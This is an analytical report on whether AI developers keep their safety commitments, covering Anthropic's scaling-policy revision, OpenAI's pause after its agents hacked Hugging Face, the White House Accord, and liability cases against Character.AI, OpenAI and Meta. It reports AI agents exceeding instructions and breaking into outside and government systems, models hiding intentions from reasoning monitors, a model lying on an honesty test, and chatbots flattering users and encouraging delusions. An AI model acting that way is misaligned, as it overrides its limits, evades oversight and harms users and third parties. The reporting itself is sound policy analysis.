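Anthropic replaced the pause with requirements to publish. It sets safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and publicly grades its progress. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report that explains what its models could do, how well the safeguards work and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still includes the roadmap and the reports.

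Holden Karnofsky led the rewriting and had helped METR, an organisation that tests AI models, develop the idea of such policies in 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he gives a different main reason for the change: flaws in the old design. He writes that he had pushed for the change for about a year.

Karnofsky credits the old policy with the improved weapons classifiers, as Anthropic did in its own review, and says many teams had to cooperate on them. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the product and make them cheap to run. Others had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption and make sure partner companies selling Claude ran the same classifiers. Karnofsky believes that without something like the policy, only some people would have made this a priority and the protection would have been weak. He is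 unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

People generally understood the next levels to require protecting the weights against thieves working for a government. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the capabilities that would trigger this requirement within two years. Karnofsky sees no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing, potentially for years, or doing something equally drastic. Staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work, or improve security step by step and hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

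The policy also affected how Anthropic judged its own models. If the company had found that a model had crossed a threshold, it would have faced requirements it couldn't meet, and Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. GovAI reports the same concern, that a policy like this can produce a misleading picture of the risk.

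A pause might not have persuaded anyone else either. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk of helping weapon-makers was low. More than nine months later, after a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects future models to spend a long time in this "grey zone", and he thinks a company that stopped there would seem to be crying wolf. He can imagine a situation in which a company pausing on its own would be the best way to raise the alarm, but he doesn't want to be bound to it in advance.

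This is a serious defence, because the public may be safer without a promise that gives a company a reason to underestimate danger, if keeping it would only let less careful rivals take the lead. But the argument depends on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals and on its research mattering as much as it thinks, and Anthropic itself judges both.

Critics object that other people had relied on the promise. A post titled *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asks how much Anthropic benefited from people's reactions to commitments it later abandoned. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled many conversations in which Anthropic employees called the policy an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that its commitments were binding. He points out that the policy always allowed revision,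 including when other developers made no similar commitments.

The original idea also had an escape clause. In 2023 METR suggested that a company might sometimes carry on if its rivals were rushing ahead, but that it should then tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks this language assumed a much clearer line between safe and dangerous models than exists.

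The criticism also matters for Amodei's theory that good practices spread because they attract recruits. Anyone who turned down another company because of Anthropic's promise to pause did so for a policy that lasted less than two and a half years. Future candidates have reason to value such promises less, which gives companies less reason to make them.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, so that it may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also stay more protective than the rival. This exception is narrower than a general freedom to revise the policy because it applies only after a rival's release. However, it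 also allows the least careful developer to lower the standard for a more careful one.

### Arguments about whether a rule applies

Anthropic changed its rules openly. In three other cases, the company left its rules in place and argued that they didn't cover the model it was about to release. Gallagher describes these cases in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies.

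In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "High" rating for cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project argues that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this rating required safeguards in case the model pursued aims of its own. OpenAI conceded deep in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. It said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, found the wording clear.

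In the same month, Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework commits it to new risk tests when an update materially increases performance. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the existing tests applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had run additional tests confirming the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. The Midas Project infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along, which is plausible but unproven. Because Google said it had done more testing, the dispute is partly about what it published.

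The clearest case is xAI, whose August 2025 framework ruled out releasing a model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for programming. Gallagher argues that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it can act on a computer than when it only chats. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time, just inside the limit. That result could reflect real progress, or xAI could have improved the model only until it passed.

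The Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter rules, chose these cases. But in their own answers, OpenAI, Google and xAI all said they supported their frameworks, and each decided for itself that a condition in its framework didn't hold. Karnofsky describes the same pressure from inside Anthropic. A promise to act when a model becomes dangerous depends on how that danger is judged, and in all these cases the company selling the product made the judgment.

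### How outside reviewers graded the companies

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a new edition of its AI Safety Index. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using mostly public documents and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Anthropic ranked first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

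The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause if their systems approached a danger threshold. They called this "moving the goalposts" and thought it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

Two objections concern the grades. The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks, and the reviewers included researchers who share its worries, such as Stuart Russell and David Krueger. Mistral complained that the method penalises companies that publish their model weights and leave customers to add the controls they need. Neither objection much weakens the finding about pauses, because anyone can compare a company's old policy with its new one. But the list of four doesn't identify the least careful developers, because it leaves out companies that never promised to pause.

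Tegmark told Axios that the index was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, and that more than half had answered the questionnaire after showing little interest at first. He has a stake in the index being influential. The highest grade was also only a C+, which gives customers and recruits little reason to switch companies.

### The training that OpenAI paused

OpenAI provided the best evidence of a company keeping a commitment that slowed its own development, only weeks after the reviewers had listed it among the companies backing away from theirs. On August 18, 2026, it announced that it had halted some training and was holding back its largest planned run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for this. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and preliminary evidence suggested that Astra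 might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework. At that level, according to AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026), OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards before development can resume.

The measures affected much of OpenAI's research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models meant for release. OpenAI also stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems, then checked each project before letting it continue. In mid-August, many Astra projects were still waiting for engineers to move them to more secure computers. OpenAI acknowledged significant costs and delays.

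New monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the model activity it covers, close to the 23.7% that Anthropic's older classifiers added. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. However, OpenAI's own research in 2025 showed that a model that knows about the monitoring can learn to hide its intentions in its written reasoning.

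OpenAI did this without waiting for its rivals, though Altman called for shared standards at the same time. In September it slowed down again. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), it paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without permission. A few days later it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent at its tasks and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

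It's hard to say how much of this OpenAI did because of its framework. The break-in had embarrassed the company and alarmed regulators, so OpenAI had good reasons to stop some work even without a prior promise. The suspension of Astra is better evidence that the framework mattered, because OpenAI linked it to its August 7 judgement that the model might have critical capabilities. Karnofsky's account would predict pressure to avoid such a judgement. But in February, under the same framework, OpenAI had found a reason not to apply the safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex. That model had a lower rating, and OpenAI's agents hadn't yet attacked anyone.

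Other reports raise doubts about whether OpenAI follows its own rules. The Financial Times reported that the company had dissolved the central team that tests models for catastrophic risks. A spokesperson denied this and said that the research leaders for each type of risk now reported to Jain, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). The New York Times reported in September that executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the models began to hack outside systems.

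The pauses don't seem to have frightened investors, or at least OpenAI didn't expect them to. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that Altman postponed OpenAI's stock market listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions". Meanwhile, it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, nearly double the $730 billion that Gallagher had cited earlier in the year. OpenAI may not get those terms, but the valuation it sought counts a little against the theory that funders abandon any developer that slows down.

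### The White House Accord

The day after OpenAI announced the delay, six companies made a new set of promises together. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine sets out:

1. Internal controls watch what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and keep them from hacking other systems.
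2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The companies face no penalty if they don't comply. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei described it as "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". The text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder were at the White House that day, but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that neither signed. Both of their companies had signed in 2023 and were among the six highest scorers in the study by Wang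 and colleagues.

Wang and colleagues ended that study by recommending that each commitment in the next set state what would count as fulfilling it, suit the companies making it, and let the public check the result. The Accord improves on the 2023 promises in one respect, since it is aimed at a few frontier companies and their main chip supplier. But it set no dates and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, created no common auditor or single testing method.

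*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates, which came on December 3 after the companies met the government's task force. By December 31, each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee by the same day, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

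Under this timetable a company may hire its auditor a month before it has standards to be audited against. That could be useful if the auditor helps to write them, but the companies will set the minimum. Gallagher had warned earlier in the year that auditing achieves little when a company designs the rules to be easy to pass. In finance, auditors check companies' accounts against standards written by a separate non-profit board, which a federal regulator oversees.

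An auditor also needs enough access to find what the company has missed or would prefer not to mention. The employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised is stronger in this respect than anything in the Accord. It lets evaluators talk to engineers and see models before release, instead of depending on documents the company selects. Such access would have settled some of the earlier disputes quickly. For example, an evaluator at Google could have looked up which model Deep Think was running on.

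Access doesn't make an evaluator independent, however. Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluations, and any company can decline to renew a contract with an evaluator who causes trouble. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers should be "candid and disinterested". Readers can't tell whether they meet that standard until they publish a judgement that goes against the company's interests.

### What the kept promises have in common

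The companies kept promises when they could limit the burden through their own work. Anthropic's engineers could make the weapons classifiers cheaper to run, and OpenAI's could move Astra to more secure computers and then resume training. But nobody at Anthropic knew how to protect a model from a determined government within two years, so a pause until that protection was in place could have lasted indefinitely.

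A company deciding whether to keep a promise to pause weighs a monthly cost against a one-time loss, as in the worked example of the less flattering chatbot. To use invented figures, if a pause costs the company $400 million a month and breaking the promise would cost it $1 billion once, as staff resign and customers leave, it will keep the promise for a two-week pause, which costs about $200 million, but not for a two-year pause, which costs $9.6 billion.

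A developer also loses less if it breaks a promise before it would have to keep it. If it rewrites its policy a year earlier, when it has no model that would trigger a pause, perhaps only $200 million worth of staff and customers will leave. Companies are therefore likely to drop an open-ended promise to pause by revising the policy, well before anyone can catch them violating it. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", but Anthropic changed its policy as soon as it could foresee the inconvenience.

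The commitments Anthropic kept in the same revision fit this account. It promised to maintain the classifiers and the other ASL-3 protections regardless of what other developers did, though it could have made every safeguard conditional on its rivals' behaviour. By then the classifiers cost little enough that Anthropic could keep them even without a promise to pause.

The promises that companies kept had also become part of someone's job. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer who takes part in decisions across the company that affect the classifiers, so staff who want to keep the classifiers don't have to win the argument for them again at each release. OpenAI's 30-minute limit works similarly, because staff agreed on the response before they knew which project they would have to stop. Only two of the 16 companies in the study by Wang and colleagues could show that their safety teams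 had this kind of authority.

OpenAI's pause also had an advantage that a company can't arrange for itself, because everyone could identify the victim, Hugging Face, and nobody disputed whose agents had attacked it. The rules that OpenAI, Google and xAI interpreted in their own favour concerned harms that hadn't happened. In these cases, no company stopped for months solely because its policy required it to, without an incident to prompt it.

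By the same reasoning, the signatories of the Accord will probably meet their December deadlines. Hiring an auditor and forming a team cost very little next to what these companies spend on computing, and both tasks have a clear end. The commitments will be harder to keep when an auditor finds a serious fault in a model that is ready for sale. The board committee is supposed to make sure the company corrects it, but the company will decide whether to delay the release until the fault is fixed.

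## Lawsuits and insurance: making harm costly to the company

Companies face no penalty for breaking their White House Accord promises, but they may be sued if their products harm someone. A lawsuit can turn that harm from an externality into a business cost. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, alleges that Google's AI-written search summaries invented a lawsuit against it by the state's attorney general, and that customers cancelled contracts after reading the claim. According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, Wolf River puts its lost sales in 2024 at $25 million and is asking Google for more than $110 million. Wolf River is suing over what a summary said about it, not as a customer, so without the suit Google would have had little reason to count those lost sales among its own costs.

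Wolf River is better placed than most victims of AI because it knows who harmed it, has sales records and is suing a company that can afford to pay.

### Harm that courts miss

Many victims never sue, because they don't connect the harm with the product or have lost too little to hire a lawyer. In an invented example, a chatbot fault does $100 million of harm a year and would cost $20 million a year to fix. If one victim in ten sues and half of those win full compensation, the company pays $5 million a year, so it saves money by leaving the fault alone. Courts would have to award four times the harm in every successful case for the company to break even on the fix. US courts can add punitive damages, but companies know they do so only in some cases.

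Victims who sue must show that the product caused the harm. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* explains that companies can contest duty, injury and causation even after a court has rejected their broader claims to immunity. In December 2025, a federal court in New York dismissed addiction claims against the betting company DraftKings because the state's product liability law requires a physical injury. If other courts take the same view of chatbots, people who became dependent on one or fell out with their families over its advice would have no product liability claim. Developers would then have a strong legal reason to prevent suicides and a much weaker one to make everyday advice more candid.

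Victims also can't collect more than the company has, and a small company can reach that limit through ordinary lawsuits and losses.

### Character.AI, from the first lawsuit to the auction

Character.AI lets people create chatbots that play characters and talk to them for as long as they like. Two former Google employees founded the company in 2021, and Google licensed the company's technology and rehired them in 2024, according to Mint. That year Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had become obsessively attached to a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character, died by suicide. His mother sued the company, and other families later did too.

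Over the next year Character.AI introduced a separate version for under-18s and a feature called Parental Insights, but serious gaps remained. In September 2025 two campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, published a test of 50 of its chatbots using accounts for 13- to 15-year-olds. The testers received an unsuitable message every five minutes on average, although they sometimes steered the conversation that way. When they stopped chatting, the app sent notifications and emails in the character's voice to bring them back. The Bangladeshi newspaper Ajker Patrika's *তারকাদের ছদ্মবেশে কিশোর-কিশোরীদের সঙ্গে আপত্তিকর আলাপ করছে এআই চ্যাটবট* adds that the company had adjusted its filters after many users complained that they were too strict for fiction. So even while it faced a lawsuit over a child's death, the company was under pressure from customers to loosen its safeguards.

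Legal pressure grew that autumn. In September the Federal Trade Commission ordered Character.AI and six other companies to explain how they protected minors. On October 28 a group of senators introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The next day Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25 and limit them to two hours a day until then (Decrypt, *Character.AI Halts Teen Chats After Tragedies*). By the company's count, about 10% of its 20 million monthly users were minors (Origo, *Végleg kitiltja a tiniket a népszerű MI chatbot*, 2025).

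In early 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several of the families' cases. Kentucky sued in January, alleging that the chatbots had led children into self-harm, and Pennsylvania sued in May over a chatbot that had allegedly posed as a licensed psychiatrist. On October 12 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

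The accounts suggest that Character.AI would have been in trouble even without any lawsuits. Playtech's *Character.AI a ajuns în faliment, iar cifrele din acte sunt un avertisment* reports from the bankruptcy filings that the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff from January to August 2026, or about $9.5 million a month. Its revenue had been rising but was only $5.3 million in August. At that average rate of spending, computing and staff alone would have led to a loss of more than $4 million that month.

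The company said it was actually losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Legal fees and settlements may account for some of the remaining $4 million to $5 million, but so may marketing, payment fees and the lower revenue of earlier months. The lawsuits may also have discouraged investors, whose money the company needed to cover its losses, and that harm would not appear in its accounts. The lawsuits probably hastened the bankruptcy, but I doubt they caused it.

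The lawsuits better explain why Character.AI ended chat for teenagers, a change that may have cost it very little. In 2026 it had 12 million monthly users, and it earned about 44 cents a month from each and spent about 58 cents on computing. Teenagers probably paid less than adults, so turning them away may have saved money, whereas a profitable company would have given up more by doing the same.

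It is also unclear whether the teenagers stopped using AI companions. Character.AI's monthly users fell by about eight million in a year, far more than its roughly two million known minors. Some of the others may have been teenagers who had given a false age, but adults also had reason to leave because the company added advertising and usage limits. The totals don't show where anyone went. Scott Kollins, chief medical officer of the online safety company Aura, told Decrypt that companion apps were "flooding into the hands of children" and changing their names to avoid scrutiny. If he is right, a teenager could easily have found a substitute, perhaps with weaker safeguards.

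Character.AI's bankruptcy shows how liability can fail when a company is small. The company estimated its debts at $50 million to $100 million and hopes to settle all the legal claims against it in the bankruptcy. On December 2, 2026, it announced that it would sell its app and business for $24.7 million in cash and license its technology to Disney for $20 million, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. If the debts came to $100 million and the company had nothing else to distribute, its creditors, including any injured users, would get less than 45 cents on the dollar.

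Character.AI's product will probably survive. The buyer is Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by the venture fund Octave. Buyers in US bankruptcy sales usually don't take on the seller's old debts. A judge in Delaware is due to consider the sales on December 7 and 8. Character.AI has promised not to transfer the accounts or data of under-18s, but 42 state attorneys general oppose the sale of other users' chats, some of which describe suicidal thoughts. They object that the contract doesn't oblige the buyer to honour the old privacy policies, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026).

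### The suits against OpenAI

OpenAI is a much richer defendant, so its size protects it less. The Raine family, whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide, sued it in August 2025. By November, lawyers were asking a California court to handle eight such cases together. Five concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court agreed to coordinate 12 cases, or 13 by some counts.

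Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Lawyers for both estates allege that ChatGPT had encouraged his delusions, including the belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI tried to stop the federal suit brought on behalf of Soelberg's estate because the family already had a case in state court, but a judge let both continue in April 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Adams was allegedly harmed only through her son's use of ChatGPT, so if her estate wins, OpenAI will have to account for harm to people who aren't its customers. Causation is hard to prove, however, partly because OpenAI's lawyers can point to Soelberg's divorce and alcohol abuse.

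The families also need the courts to settle several points of law. Product liability law covers products, but OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a "software based service". In the Setzer case against Character.AI, a federal judge let claims about the chatbot's design go ahead in May 2025. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reads this ruling as treating the chatbot as a product, while Mondaq says the question remained open. The parties settled before the court decided whether the claims were true. Companies may also invoke the First Amendment or Section 230, a law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. Plaintiffs try to avoid both defences by attacking a product's design. Their complaints against OpenAI include its "sycophantic design", so a court could in principle make the company pay damages for a chatbot that flatters its users.

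State governments have an easier argument. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. They mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful. A state can sue over misleading claims without waiting for each victim to find a lawyer, and it may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

This approach also exposes companies to lawsuits over broken promises. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states accuse OpenAI of putting up a façade of safety, citing, among other examples, an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. A developer that expects such suits has a reason to keep its promises, but also to make vaguer ones, like Anthropic's current safety goals.

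California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the attack on Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models without adequate safeguards even though it knew they were dangerous. He says the company reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He wants the court to order secure testing and monitoring, take away profits from the alleged misconduct and impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*).

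The size of that penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. Counting eighty incidents would cost each defendant $200,000, too little to matter much to OpenAI, while counting a million misled users would cost $2.5 billion.

Bonta also calls OpenAI's testing a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. If the court agrees, it could order safer testing before a disaster happens. That would help with extreme risks, because no company could pay for the damage after a catastrophe.

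All these cases were still pending in early December 2026. The table sets them beside OpenAI's safety changes.

| Suit | Main allegation | Safety changes around that time |
|---|---|---|
| Raine family, August 2025 | ChatGPT contributed to a teenager's suicide | GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o earlier in the month; parental controls followed in September |
| Coordinated California cases, February 2026 | Deaths, delusions and other harm to users | OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement the day before the hearing on coordination |
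| Florida and eight other states, June and October 2026 | Misleading safety claims and misuse of children's data | OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children |
| California, November 2026 | Unsafe testing led to the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI had paused some training and tightened monitoring in August |

OpenAI acted before both the Raine suit and California's. Liability may still have mattered, because a company can change a product to avoid a suit or to look better when one comes. The parental controls and the end of GPT-4o are more consistent with legal pressure, but OpenAI had other reasons for both. In September 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware were also pressing it on child safety while they reviewed its plan to restructure, according to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*. The review gave them influence only while OpenAI needed their approval.

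### Meta's settlement and the payment that depends on rivals

Many of the October claims resemble the ones that states had just settled with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The states had sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it designed its apps to hook children and hid the harm. The trial began in Oakland, California, on August 18, 2026, and Meta settled eight days later without admitting wrongdoing. The four states at trial had been seeking about $200 billion.

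Evidence from the case shows that fear of lawsuits had already produced a feature that Meta could point to in court but hardly anyone used. George Volichenko, a data scientist who had worked on Instagram's teen well-being team, testified that only 0.165% of teenagers had turned on an optional prompt to take a break. When he raised this, his manager allegedly told him not to worry, because the team existed partly to protect Meta against coming lawsuits. Meta had also estimated that hiding the number of "likes" on posts would cut its advertising revenue by 1%, and decided against making this the default, according to evidence described in Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures*.

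Under the settlement, Meta must hide likes for teenagers by default, prompt them after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and mute notifications at night and during school hours. Teenagers can use the two apps for a total of two hours a day unless a parent lifts the limit. Direct messages don't count toward the limit. Meta has to keep most of these measures for ten years.

What makes the settlement unusual is that some terms depend on what YouTube, TikTok and Snap do.

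| Term | If the rivals don't join | If the rivals join |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's payment to the states over ten years | At least $12.1 billion | Up to $17.1 billion |
| Daily limit for teenagers | Two hours across both apps | One hour on each app |
| Overnight block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| How long the daily limit and overnight block last | Five years | Ten years |

Meta (2026) gives slightly higher sums, $12.7 billion guaranteed and $5.3 billion conditional, apparently because it includes a separate settlement with Texas. Even under the tighter daily limit, a teenager who uses both apps could still spend two hours a day on them.

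A rival can join by settling on similar terms, becoming subject to a law with equivalent requirements, or complying voluntarily and letting someone verify it (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). Meta owes the full sum only if YouTube and TikTok also make matching payments.

The states collect about $5 billion more if they can bring the rivals in, which gives their attorneys general a reason to sue or threaten companies that hold out. The rivals get no payment for joining. Under another clause, a state that settles comparable claims with a rival on more favourable terms must give Meta the same treatment, which discourages states from offering rivals an easier deal.

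Meta is protected whether or not its rivals join. If they refuse, it saves the $5 billion and can drop its strictest limits after five years. If they join, it pays about half a billion dollars a year more, roughly a quarter of 1% of its 2025 revenue, but teenagers can no longer escape its limits by opening TikTok. Meta says that "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another". It has an obvious interest in saying so, but it also agreed to pay more if its rivals join. The rivals have a harder choice, because staying out may gain them the time that teenagers can't spend on Instagram but risks a lawsuit from states that have just won billions.

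This resembles the common rules in Gan's model, which companies prefer to restraining themselves alone. Although Meta had lobbied against the Kids Online Safety Act, it told reporters that a law from Congress would have been the best answer, according to Mekelburg, Griffin and Levine in *Meta's campaign on teen safeguards puts TikTok, YouTube, Snap on back foot*.

TikTok agreed to similar product changes in its own deal with Alabama a month later. It will pay the state $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with it. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls Meta's conditional payment a bounty for imposing specific rules on its competitors, and could find no precedent for it. Her objection is serious because officials who will receive billions if rivals adopt Meta's package have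 less reason to ask whether another package would protect children better.

Other critics doubt the measures themselves. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader who testified at the trial, wants Meta to have to show, using independent measurements, that harm has fallen. An outside auditor will check Meta's compliance, but only for five years. Meta doesn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations, and the public is unlikely to see its reports. The legal scholar Danielle Citron called the changes "weak sauce" because parents can switch off the defaults. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thinks the settlement goes too far. EFF (2026) objects that Meta will have to collect more information about teenagers and may block material on sexuality and abortion as unsuitable for their age.

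Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the day the parties announced it, after questioning the lawyers about it (Atkins (2026), in *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). She called it a good-faith approach to changing Meta's conduct as well as providing money, according to News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (2026).

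Meta can easily afford the settlement. Rossini (2026), in *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax*, calculates that even the full sum is about 1% of the revenue Meta can expect over the decade. The new defaults matter more, because they require a change that Meta once rejected as too expensive. But the strictest defaults will lapse in 2031 unless rivals join, so part of the change in incentives may not last.

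A settlement sets no legal precedent for AI companies, but it shows them what states can win. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that AI developers won't have five to seven years to "drag out their kid/teen strategy".

### How common practice becomes a legal duty

In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to show that the company took less than reasonable care. The law seldom spells out what reasonable care means for a new technology, so courts turn to common practice in the industry.

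Wildeford describes how a voluntary measure can acquire legal force. Some companies adopt it to deal with a recognised risk, experts come to agree that it works, and it becomes common, though not necessarily universal. He draws on work by the legal researchers Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think existing law could already apply to a developer that fails to take reasonable steps against malicious use.

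Weapons classifiers could follow this path. When they added 23.7% to computing, a developer without them could have told a jury that they were too expensive. At 1%, that excuse is much weaker. Suppose most large developers adopt them and someone then uses an unprotected model to make a chemical weapon. The victims' lawyers would ask the jury why this company left out a cheap safeguard that its rivals had. The competitors' behaviour would raise *L* for that company without any new law, and the increase would outlast the news coverage because every future plaintiff could make the same comparison.

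The same process can protect companies when the whole industry is careless. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson complained of being singled out "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". If every developer struggles to control its agents, OpenAI can argue that it met the industry standard. Similarly, when four leading companies weaken their promises to pause, each makes the others' decisions easier to defend.

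US courts don't have to accept this defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried such radios, but the appeals court held the owners responsible because a whole industry may be slow to adopt an available and useful device. Common practice is therefore evidence of reasonable care but doesn't prove it. Some of the families suing OpenAI try to avoid the question of common practice by arguing that ChatGPT's conduct broke California's law against deliberately encouraging suicide, and that breaking a safety law is careless whatever other companies do.

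A developer can also keep the standard unclear by not describing its safeguards publicly. People can compare a published safeguard with the company's later products and with its rivals' products, so lawyers may advise against describing it in detail. The strength of this effect would depend on cases that courts haven't yet decided.

### What insurers have done

Lawsuits are rare and unpredictable, but insurance premiums are due every year. An insurer that charges careful companies less can therefore give them a reason to invest in safety every year. Suppose a developer pays $5 million a year for cover, or $3 million if an outside auditor has approved its safeguards, and the yearly audit costs $1 million. The audit saves the developer $1 million a year, even when chatbots are not in the news.

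Insurers now ask companies seeking cover for records of bias tests, evaluation results and model cards, according to Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026). If an insurer writes a company's answers into the policy, it may be able to refuse a claim when those answers turn out to be wrong, which gives the company a financial reason to describe its safeguards honestly. This falls well short of requiring an outside audit, because the company supplies the documents and the insurer may not check them until someone makes a claim.

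The more visible trend is for insurers to withdraw coverage for AI harm. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording most US commercial insurers use, published clauses that exclude generative AI harm from general liability policies. By the middle of the year insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion, for any claim arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone (National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*).

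A filing only gives an insurer permission to use an exclusion. AIG told regulators it had no immediate plans to use its own, and Bloomberg Law calls the rollout limited so far. Jones Day's *A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) points out that many existing policies still cover losses that involve AI.

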